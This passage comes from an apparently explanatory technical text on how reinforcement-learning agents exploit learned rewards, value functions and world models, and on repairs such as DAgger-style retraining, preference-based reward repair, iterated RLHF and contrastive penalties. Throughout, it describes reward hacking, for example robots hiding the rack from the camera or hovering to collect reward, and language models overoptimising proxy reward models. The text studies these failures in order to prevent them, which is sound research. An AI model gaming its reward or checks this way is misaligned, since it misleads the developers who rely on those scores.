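The learner also failed when trained on expert data. It soon drifted to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. A toy problem in the same paper, with two states and two actions, helps explain this. The best policy alternates between the actions: action 1 in the first state, which earns 1, then action 0 in the second, which earns nothing but leads back to the first. Expert data contain each action only in the state where it is correct. A method that generalises across states therefore assigns action 1 a value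 of 5.26 in both states and action 0 only 4.74 (with $\gamma = 0.9$). It chooses action 1 in both states, gets stuck in the second and earns 1 in total, because the data contain no examples of what happens after a wrong action.

An agent can sometimes learn without acting. DDPG learned two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from just 5,000 steps of random movement, because random movement covers nearly all of such a small space. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found failures similar to those on Hopper in several Atari games, where existing algorithms trained on data from a single policy did worse than that policy.

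### Is bootstrapping to blame?

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) found in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of errors through the Bellman update, as in the four-state chain, only partly explains the passive agent's failure. They repeated the side-by-side experiment on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, and the passive agent again generally failed. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in over 75 percent of states on average. Yet the passive network strongly overestimated values in only about 12 games.

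They then trained both agents towards the active agent's targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games they tried.

In a harsher test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on new data the original generated. The copy started out as good as the original, and its data came from its own initial policy, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the value network learned by plain regression on the returns that followed each action, without bootstrapping. The network predicted well for the actions the original usually took and badly for the others, and overestimating a few of those was enough to ruin the policy.

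Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. As in reward models, the cause is that the network extrapolates to inputs its data barely cover.

More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, and a larger store of past transitions mostly delayed the decline. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 percent of the agent's training data came from its own actions, and it disappeared at 50 percent. Ostrovski and colleagues did not test whether a similar share would be enough outside Atari.

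### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

In offline Q-learning, the next state $s'$ in every target comes from the dataset, so only the action $a'$ can be new. Throwing the mug at D is one such action, and restricting the robot to actions resembling those recorded in that state would exclude it.

Now suppose the mug is balanced on the kitchen tap, and nothing like this occurs in the data. The value of every action there is a guess, even for an ordinary action such as closing the gripper. The restriction on actions no longer helps, because the data contains no actions from that state to compare with.

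A trained agent can drift into such states when small errors in its movements add up, and a planner can reach them in its world model without moving. The world model may predict a state that cannot occur, and the value function may then overrate it. Limiting the learned value where data are sparse addresses the overrating, but the world model can also wrongly predict a familiar state, where those limits don't apply. For example, if it wrongly predicts that a mug slid across the table ends up in the rack, the value function will correctly score a mug in the rack as a success.

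### When a world model reverses the ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this last kind of error on its own, with the reward assumed correct. Let $T$ be the true transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, and $T'$ the learned one. The pair is exploitable if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

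For example, suppose carrying the mug succeeds 80 percent of the time in both reality and the world model. Sliding it succeeds 20 percent of the time in reality but 90 percent in the world model. An agent that trains inside the world model will learn to slide the mug.

The definition follows Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards, and the main theorem extends their result to transition models. Under the same conditions on states, actions and policies, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless one of them gives all policies the same return or both rank all policies identically. As with rewards, restricting the agent to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this.

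The expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, so the earlier proof does not carry over. The new proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after it form the pair that the definition requires. If no policy has such a change, the two returns always rise and fall together. The proof then shows that the two models must rank all policies alike, using the fact that the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

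For a finite list of policies, the news is worse than for rewards, because the guarantee that non-trivial safe pairs exist does not carry over to transition models. (The 2026 paper also adds a missing condition to the guarantee for rewards: the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line.)

A reversal may of course be too small to matter. The paper therefore also asks how large it can get when both models rank the two policies in opposite orders by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the world model misplaces for any state and action. No reversal exceeds $\varepsilon$ as long as the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

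$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a world model that misplaces at most 0.1 percent of the probability, solving for $\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, a horizon of 10 steps, gives a worst possible reversal of about 0.09, out of a highest possible return of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a horizon of 100 steps, the worst reversal is about 9, out of a highest possible return of 100. Making the horizon ten times longer therefore makes the worst reversal about ten times larger as a share of the highest possible return. A typical world model may do far better than these worst cases, but few learned models come with a guarantee of 0.1 percent for every state and action, especially those absent from the data.

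### Using a value as a reward

Even a correct value function can cause bad behavior if an agent receives its output as a reward. At D, with the mug above the rack, the true value is 1, because success is one step away. Suppose the robot receives that 1 as a reward for every step it spends there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, hovering forever gives a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while lowering the mug ends the episode and forgoes nearly all of that return. The value already includes the future success, so giving it as a reward at every step counts that success repeatedly.

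This can happen by accident when a reward model learns from human choices. A person comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends with the mug above the rack because they expect the task to go well from there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, model such a person as judging a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state. The standard training method assumes that the person considers only the rewards.

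They prove that, in a simple case, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In this case, each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all states, and there are unlimited data. The reward in the shared starting state cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two end states. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

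How much harm this does depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues construct one with three states where it does as much as possible:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and leads to the instrumental state.
- The instrumental state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward $M$ and always leads back to the common state.

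The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step. The best policy always moves on and averages $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$, which is 1.12 when $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$. The worst policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, averaging −1.

With these numbers, the common, instrumental and goal states have values of 0, 16.8 and 18.9, measured from the common state. The instrumental state is unpleasant, but its value is nearly as high as the goal's because the goal is only one step away. An agent that receives these values as rewards can average 16.8 by staying in the instrumental state. It would average only 2.1 by moving on, because it would spend most of its time in the common state, so it adopts the worst possible policy and stays.

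A small admixture of value is enough. Let the learned reward be

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $\beta$ is the share of value in the mixture. In the example, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 13 percent. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1/1{,}000$, about 0.2 percent suffices. The general theorem states that for any fixed share above zero, however small, the worst policy wins if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

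The theorem covers only this three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some state on the way to them is easy to stay in, has a high value and gives less reward than the average. They concede that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of this form. Their best real example is Montezuma's Revenge, one of the Atari games in which Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score collapse. The player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high on the way to the key and the agent could collect it indefinitely.

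A known way to reward progress without this side effect is to reward changes in value. If the robot receives $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$ on top of the true reward, hovering at D adds $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ per step. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the same total whatever the robot does, so lowering the mug is again better than hovering, by exactly 1. But this method requires knowing which part of a learned score is value and which is reward, which can't be determined from the comparisons alone.

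Lowering the scores of unfamiliar states would not help either, because the top of the ladder and the mug above the rack appear in almost every successful recording. The agent stays in these states for an unusually long time, which a model that scores one frame at a time cannot detect.

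## Why retraining on newly visited states is often not enough

Developers can respond to an exploit by labelling the states the agent now visits, retraining the learned score on the enlarged dataset, training the agent on the new score, and repeating the process. This adds data from the states the agent actually reaches, and it sometimes works. In the Atari experiments with human preferences, persistent reward hacking appeared only with frozen reward models.

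### The best case

The strongest theoretical support for the retraining loop comes from imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyse a version called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

Suppose a policy learns only from the expert's recordings and picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. After its first mistake, it may reach a state the expert never visited and then err at every remaining step. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the expected extra loss over $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$, which is 10 for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent.

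DAgger runs the trained policy, has the expert label each visited state with the action it would have taken, adds these labels to the earlier data, and retrains on all of it. A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on the states it visits has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover at a cost of 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If a mistake is irreversible, such as breaking the mug, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the bound back to 10.

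It remains to show that the rounds lead to a low error rate. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error of policy $\pi$ on the states recorded in round $i$. After $N$ rounds,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N$$

The left side averages each policy's error on its own states, before it has trained on them. The right side is the error of the best single policy on all the data combined, plus a term $\gamma_N$ that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so if a single policy can fit all the data, some policy in the sequence has low error on the states it visits. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to $T$.

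Ross and colleagues proved this for copied actions, but the same inequality applies to scores. Let $r_i$ be the reward model of round $i$, and measure its error on the states that the agent trained on it visits. Under the same assumptions, at least one of these reward models is accurate about the agent it produces. If it is also accurate about a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, meaning some trusted behaviour used for comparison, then

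$$J_{R^*}(\pi_i) \approx J_{r_i}(\pi_i) \ge J_{r_i}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx J_{R^*}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The approximations hold because the model is accurate on the states each policy visits, and the inequality holds because the agent maximises the model's score. The agent is therefore at least about as good as the reference policy.

This argument requires correct labels for the visited states, a model flexible enough to fit them all, and retraining that comes close to the best fit in every round. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally lack. Even then, it guarantees only one good round among many, and the agent may still find exploits in the others.

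DAgger works well where its assumptions roughly hold. In a kart-racing game on a floating track, a human showed the correct steering for about 1,000 images per round. The policy trained by DAgger almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. A policy trained only on laps driven by the expert did not improve with more of them, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained on expert play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped early and so never showed how to get away from one. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to get free.

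### Labels that count failure as progress

The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so correct labels took almost no effort to get. A kitchen robot has no such program, and substitutes that are easier to get can make an exploit worse.

Developers train a progress model on successful videos by labeling each frame with its position in the clip. If they label the agent's own runs the same way, the last frame of a failed run gets a 1. Suppose the mug robot hides the rack behind its gripper from frame 61 to frame 100 of a 100-frame run. Those frames get labels averaging about 0.8, although the right score is 0. The model previously overrated such frames by accident, but retraining on these labels teaches it to overrate them, and each further round adds more wrong labels.

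*UR-VC* (2026) points out that time labels are unreliable even across successful runs, since a nearly finished state in a slow run can get a lower label than a less advanced state in a fast one. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) adds that time labels are valid only if no two moments look alike. In its test, the model learned nothing usable from a mirrored sequence, in which the same scene appears at two times with different labels. A robot that picks up a mug and puts it back creates such a sequence.

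The model cannot reliably label the new states itself either. *TimeRewarder* (2025) warns that reward models trained only on successes may overrate failures and underrate successes once an agent starts exploring. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) scores video-game play by how steadily it seems to progress. A well-trained scorer gave 0.77 to a good run and −0.04 to a bad one, but a scorer trained on a different level gave 0.66 to a run that ended in a dead end. In another unfamiliar game with a moving background, a run with clear progress scored only 0.15.

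Failed runs can be labelled correctly, but people have to look at them. For *Event2Reward* (2026), annotators went through about 100,000 recordings of real robots and marked where progress stalled, reversed or recovered. Only normal successful runs kept their time labels. The model learns from comparisons between marked moments, so the annotators did not have to give each frame a percentage. *Robometer* (2026) compares whole runs with each other, on the grounds that absolute progress in a failed run is ambiguous. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needs no labels for the agent's runs because it lowers the scores of whatever the agent visits.

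Even then the labels can be wrong, as with the hovering robot hand that seemed to grasp its object.

### Diluted corrections and the next exploit

Now suppose developers correctly label 500 frames of the hidden rack as 0 and add them, bringing the dataset to 100,000 frames. If every frame counts equally, the new ones carry 0.5 percent of the weight in the training loss.

Whether that is enough depends on how well the model can tell these frames from others. A large network trained for long enough can fit a small group of frames that look distinctive. But say the data also contain 2,000 frames of successful runs in which the arm briefly covers the rack just before the mug lands, each correctly labelled 0.9. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, the score with the smallest squared error for both is

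$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 0.9 + 500 \times 0}{2{,}500} = 0.72$$

The agent still gets a high reward from the exploit. Counting each new frame 20 times lowers the score to 0.15, but the successful frames then get 0.15 too, so the agent loses a useful signal shortly before the end of the task. Reweighting only shifts the error from the new frames to the successful ones. Better input, such as a second camera, would solve this.

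New data can also crowd out the other training data. In the Mario experiment, where stages were about 4,250 long, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 when the expert took over part of the time in early rounds, and 2,980 when it didn't. Ross and colleagues suspect that without the expert's help, too much of the early data showed Mario stuck in the same place. The difference is small, but any agent that stays in one exploit for thousands of frames could fill its training data with near-copies of the same situation.

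Retraining may correct a score on the states the agent visits but leave errors on others. Suppose a score has independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 on 1,000 kinds of unfamiliar state that are all equally good, and each round of labelling corrects only the kind the agent currently prefers. The agent first picks a kind that the score overrates by about 3.2. After 10 rounds, the most overrated remaining kind is still overrated by about 2.3, and after 100 rounds by about 1.3. Later rounds help less because moderate errors are more common than large ones. If each correction also covered the 9 most similar kinds, the process would need only about a tenth as many rounds, so success depends heavily on how far each label generalises.

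Because neural networks generalise widely, retraining one also changes its scores for states that nobody relabelled. This can bring back an old exploit, especially if developers train only on the latest batch. The robot may hide the rack in one round, hold a plate in front of the camera in the next, and then go back to hiding the rack once the frames that corrected it are no longer in the data. DAgger avoids this by keeping the data from every round, but its dataset therefore keeps growing.

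### Scores that fail to train a new agent

Even if retraining produces a well-behaved agent, the learned reward may be wrong in many states that this agent no longer visits. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing the reward models after retraining and using them to train new agents from random starting weights. They call the original agent the sampler and the new one the relearner. A relearning failure occurs when the sampler does well on the true reward but the relearner does badly on it.

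Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward and loses a little for strong movements. A program compared pairs of 50-step clips using the true reward, with some random noise in its choices. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained, up to a total of 8 million steps. It trained for 20,000 steps between rounds when the total was 1 million, and 160,000 when it was 8 million. For each setting, they ran the loop ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model.

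Longer training made the samplers better and the relearners worse, possibly because it changed the comparison data. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from poor to good running. With 8 million, the sampler improved so much between rounds that most clips showed good running and few showed the stages before it. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model then overfits to good running and guides beginners poorly. This would hurt relearners, which all start as beginners, but not the sampler, which no longer needed that guidance.

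This result weakens the case for the repair loop, because collecting the agent's latest states is supposed to be its strength. It also shows why the sampler's performance is a poor test of the reward model. Developers who only want one policy for one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. A relearning failure matters to those who want to train a stronger agent later or use the reward model elsewhere.

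A second experiment found a different cause. The agent moved around a 20 by 20 grid, split by a wall with a narrow gap, and earned reward for staying in the inside half. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little training data from the outside half and sometimes scored cells there higher than any inside. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because the five rarely made the same large mistake in the same cell. Averaging hardly changed the samplers' performance, so testing only the samplers would have missed the improvement.

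The effect of longer sampler training did not appear in a simpler 10-by-10 grid. Both main environments are also simple, and it is unclear whether the same causes explain the collapse of new agents on frozen Atari rewards.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

The loop can do much better when developers choose carefully what to compare and what to change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward, $r_{\text{proxy}}$, and learns an additive correction, $g$. Each round of the method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), trains a policy on the corrected reward, pairs its runs with runs of a reference policy, collects a preference between the runs in each pair, and refits $g$ on all the preferences so far.

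Suppose the task is to steer a fleet of self-driving cars so that motorway traffic flows well, and the hand-written reward is average speed. The trained cars block the on-ramp, because merging traffic would slow everyone down. Say blocking scores 10 and letting others merge scores 8, while people prefer merging. The correction can raise the 8 or lower the 10, and the preference alone doesn't determine which. PBRR's loss favours lowering:

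$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^-}\big[g(\tau_w)^2\big]$$

Here $\tau_w$ is the preferred run, $\tau_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly, and the second term discourages changing their rewards. For the remaining pairs, $D^-$, the third term keeps the correction to the preferred run's reward near zero, so most of the change falls on the rejected run. A contrastive penalty similarly determines which score to lower. The weights on the second and third terms shrink over the rounds, in case the hand-written reward was wrong in other ways.

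The researchers tested PBRR on traffic control, lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, and a gridworld where a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. Within the budgets they tried, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. In every environment except traffic control, it significantly beat each alternative in at least one round. Several alternatives oscillated or got worse as they received more preferences, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in the policy. When PBRR used the ordinary preference loss, it became less stable and overrated the reference policy's poor actions.

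The method also has a guarantee close to the one derived above. Once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference. By then, the data already contain comparisons between the two. If the reference were better, a reward that fits those comparisons would rank it higher, and the policy could not maximise that reward. The formal theorem assumes error-free preferences between all possible pairs of runs, a reward that fits them all, and a policy that fully maximises it. The guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor, although PBRR still did well in experiments with a randomly initialised reference.

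The repaired rewards reliably trained new policies from different random seeds, the kind of test that many of McKinney's reward models failed. Training longer on them gave equal or better results in the traffic control and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, training for longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse by the true reward. The corrections had removed the exploits that policies found within the usual training time, but policies apparently found others when trained longer.

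PBRR needed a hand-written reward that already captured much of the task, a reference policy, and comparisons between whole runs. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons. A person making them instead would have to judge insulin runs of 5,760 steps.

### Four rounds with a language model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop on language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences, and the iterated version collects new preferences on the latest model's answers. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of people, judged pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main proxy reward models had 70 million.

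After one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, regardless of how the researchers combined the data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. At high divergence, the distributions of proxy and gold scores also drifted apart again in every round, which the average scores only partly showed.

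Training on the data from all rounds worked best. The old data may have prevented old exploits from returning, but by the fourth round this method also used four times as much data. Training on a sample from all rounds, no larger than a single round's data, did only slightly better than training on the latest round alone. In this experiment, then, the amount of data mattered much more than its age, and there is little sign that forgotten exploits were a major problem. Averaging the reward models from different rounds required less training compute but did no better than using the latest model, although combined models caught up considerably when each had 160 million parameters.

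Improving the reward model does not guarantee that an agent will abandon an exploit it has already learned, so the policy needs correcting too. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. By then their answers were so uniform that further training had little variety to work with. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights brought steady improvement but did not rescue the worst runs. Restarting solves the problem, but it also discards any useful behaviour the agent had learned.

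To succeed, the loop here needed fresh gold labels in every round, a growing dataset and repeated restarts. A real laboratory would have to pay people for those labels, and people's errors may be less consistent than a gold model's.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model up to date at every training step. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model both the text of the answer and the policy's hidden states, the numbers its network computes while processing that answer. The hidden states change as the policy changes, so the reward model can detect a shift in behaviour even if the text looks ordinary. To save computation, R2M freezes most of the reward model and trains only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states.

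The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new training pair without any human labeling. Answers become more alike as training goes on, so a second term in the loss widens the gaps between their scores.

The table shows results with the training algorithm RLOO. The middle column gives the percentage of comparisons that the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 won on a chat benchmark, corrected for answer length. The last column gives the uncorrected percentage that a smaller model's summaries won.

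| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Only the scoring layer retrained | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M without training | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Retraining the scoring layer on its own judgements slightly improved results in chat but worsened them in summarisation. R2M did better in both. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the chat result fell to 25.4, so the hidden states were useful. R2M also raised the reward model's agreement with held-out preference labels from 72.3 percent to 77.4 or 78.6 percent, depending on the policy.

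These results show gains in average quality but are weaker evidence about exploits. R2M needs access to the policy's internals and a reward model that already ranks most answers correctly. If the highest-scored answer to a prompt is an exploit, it becomes the positive example in the new training pair, and training raises its score further. Unless the policy's hidden states happen to change that ranking, correcting it requires a label from outside the reward model.

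## What a contrastive penalty does to a learned score

A contrastive penalty lowers the scores of states that the agent visits much more often than they appear in the data, without needing anyone to label those states first. This catches many exploits, but it also lowers the scores of good behaviour that is rare in the data.

### The loss and its minimum

Let $f(s)$ be the learned score of a state and $y(s)$ the target that the data give for it, such as a measured reward. From here on, $d(s)$ is the state's share of the data and $\mu(s)$ its share of the agent's samples, so $\mu$ no longer stands for the data. The loss is

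$$L(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[(f(s)-y(s))^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[f(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[f(s)]\Big)$$

The first term is ordinary regression, and the second is the penalty, weighted by the constant $\alpha$. The penalty shrinks when the model lowers its scores on the agent's samples (the negatives) or raises them on the data (the positives). *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses this loss to train a model that scores engineering designs. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses the same form for value functions, with the Bellman target as $y$.

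To see what the loss does, suppose the model is a table with a separate entry for each state. The part of the loss that involves one entry is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(s)\,(f(s)-y(s))^2 + \alpha\,(\mu(s)-d(s))\,f(s)$$

At the minimum its derivative is zero, so $d(s)(f(s)-y(s)) + \alpha(\mu(s)-d(s)) = 0$. Dividing by $d(s)$ gives

$$f(s) = y(s) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(s)}{d(s)} - 1\right)$$

The penalty changes a state's score based on how common the state is in the agent's behaviour relative to the data, regardless of whether the original score was right. If the state is equally common in both, its score stays the same. If the agent never visits it, the score rises by $\alpha$, and if the agent visits it ten times as often as it appears in the data, the score falls by $9\alpha$.

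Some scores therefore end up too high, as Kumar and colleagues point out. What the penalty does lower is the average score over the agent's own samples. If the data cover every state, this average falls by

$$\alpha\sum_s \frac{(\mu(s)-d(s))^2}{d(s)}$$

which is zero only if the agent behaves exactly like the data.

### Four states of the mug robot

This example uses $\alpha = 0.1$ and four kinds of state. The "rare good route" might be a path around the far side of the table, which the robot needs when a chair blocks the usual one. The data contain few examples of it, all correctly labelled.

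| State | Share of data $d$ | Share of agent's samples $\mu$ | Target | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.60 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Goal | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Rare good route | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Blocked camera | 0 | 0.70 | none (first scored 1.4) | driven to the floor |

Before the penalty, blocking the camera had the highest score, and the robot spent 70 percent of its time doing it. After the penalty, the goal had the highest score. But the score for the rare good route fell from 1 to 0.1, below that of an ordinary step, because the robot had used the route ten times as often as it appeared in the data.

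A smaller $\alpha$ would lower the rare route's score less. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the route would keep a score of 0.91, and the blocked camera's score would still fall, but ten times more slowly. A tiny $\alpha$ is therefore enough when each score is stored separately in a table. A neural network is harder to correct because it uses the same weights to score blocked-camera frames and recorded frames that look similar. If those recorded frames have high targets, the regression term can keep the exploit's score high despite a weak penalty. Developers then need a larger $\alpha$, which lowers the rare route's score further.

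The table shows a single moment in training. Once the rare route scores 0.1, the agent will use it less, so $\mu$ will fall and the score will recover. Suppose the agent and the model reach a balance in which the agent uses both the goal and the rare route. Both must then have the same score, which the formula puts at 0.85, and the agent chooses the goal 95 percent of the time and the rare route 5 percent, the same 19 to 1 ratio as in the data. If the rare route were actually better than the goal, with a correct target of 1.2, the agent would still use it only 9 percent of the time. The penalty pulls the agent towards the choices that are common in the data, even when it is choosing among good options.

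### States with no data

The formula divides by $d(s)$, which is zero for the blocked camera, so it is undefined there. The regression term doesn't include that state, so the only part of the loss that depends on its score is $0.1 \times 0.7 \times f = 0.07f$, which has no minimum. With a learning rate of 1, each training step lowers the score by 0.07. The score reaches 0 after 20 steps and −1.4 after 40, and it keeps falling. In a neural network, this can also lower the scores of similar but harmless states.

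Clipping sets a hard limit on the score, which can be 0 if rewards always lie between 0 and 1. For value functions, the return can't exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and Kumar and colleagues suggest clamping at twice that. But a hard clip on the model's output also blocks the gradient that would raise the score again if someone later labels the state as good.

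Early stopping ends training before the score has fallen too far. It can also protect the rare route, because the push on that route is only $0.1 \times (0.20 - 0.02) = 0.018$ per step, about a quarter of the push on the blocked camera. If all recorded scores start at their targets, then after 20 steps the blocked camera's score is 0 and the rare route's is still 0.70. After 100 steps they are −5.6 and 0.22. Developers can't see the true objective, so it is hard to know when to stop. A few held-out labels for rare but good behaviour would help.

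A third option changes the penalty itself, replacing the average over the agent's samples with a log-sum-exp:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_s e^{f(s)} - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[f(s)]\Big)$$

The penalty takes this form if the negatives come from an imagined agent that maximises its average score plus a bonus for randomness (entropy). Such an agent visits each state in proportion to $e^{f(s)}$, so a state supplies fewer negatives as its score falls. With the other three scores at their targets, the blocked camera supplies 37 percent of the negatives when it scores 1.4, 13 percent when it scores 0 and 0.7 percent when it scores −3. The score still has no exact lower limit, but the penalty pushes it down more weakly as it falls, and the total penalty can't go below zero.

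It does not help the rare route, which ends up at about 0.06 in this example. The sum is also impractical, because nobody can add up $e^{f(s)}$ over all possible camera images. Kumar and colleagues instead sum over the actions in each recorded state. Even then, they found that estimates from samples were too noisy when actions had many dimensions, and that a variant using the previous policy could be more stable.

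### Energy-based models and inverse reinforcement learning

Statisticians reached the same contrast by another path. An energy-based model gives every input a number called its energy, and inputs with low energy are more probable. Writing $f$ for the negative of the energy,

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{f(s)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s e^{f(s)}$$

Training makes the data as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log p(s)$ over the data. That average equals $\log Z - \mathbb{E}_d[f]$, which is exactly the log-sum-exp penalty. Its gradient with respect to the model's weights $\theta$ is

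$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}[\nabla_\theta f(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[\nabla_\theta f(s)]$$

Each training step lowers $f$ on samples from the model and raises it on the data. Both changes are necessary. *Boltzmann machines and energy-based models* (2017) notes that a loss that only lowers the energy of the data may have no lower bound. Scores on the data could then rise without limit, which is the reverse of the blocked-camera problem.

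Exact samples from $p$ require a long random search. In 2002, Geoffrey Hinton proposed contrastive divergence, an approximation that starts each search at a real data point and runs only a few steps. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) builds on this method.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea to behaviour. It has no measured rewards and infers them from demonstrations, on the assumption that a person's chance of producing a sequence $\tau$ grows exponentially with its total reward. In a world without random events, $p(\tau) \propto e^{\sum_t r(s_t)}$. The most probable reward for the demonstrations then follows from the same kind of gradient. For a table of rewards, each step changes $r(s)$ in proportion to

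$$\text{(demonstrator's average visits to } s) - \text{(agent's average visits to } s)$$

where the agent has just trained on the current reward, with an entropy bonus. Suppose the demonstrator holds the mug above the rack for one step per run, and the robot has learned to hover there for 40. The reward for that state falls, although it appears in every demonstration, because training compares how often the two visit it.

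Learning stops when the agent's visits match the demonstrator's, so with a reward this flexible the agent copies the demonstrator. The general loss also has a regression term, which gives the agent a reason, based on measurements, to depart from the data. The larger $\alpha$ is, the less this term influences the agent.

Contrastive representation learning is a different technique from a contrastive penalty, despite the similar name. It trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, to give similar lists to two crops of the same photograph and dissimilar lists to crops of different photographs. The negatives are usually other photographs in the batch. No agent searches for high scores during training, so the training does not lower the scores of exploits. If developers reward a robot for how similar the encoder finds its camera image to a goal image, the robot can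 exploit that learned score too.

### Conservative Objective Models

The simplest complete algorithm of this kind has no agent moving through an environment. Trabucco and colleagues developed Conservative Objective Models (COMs) for problems in which engineers have a fixed set of past designs with measured results and want a better design without running new tests. A design takes the place of the state, and gradient ascent takes the place of the agent. It changes the design step by step in the direction that raises the predicted score most:

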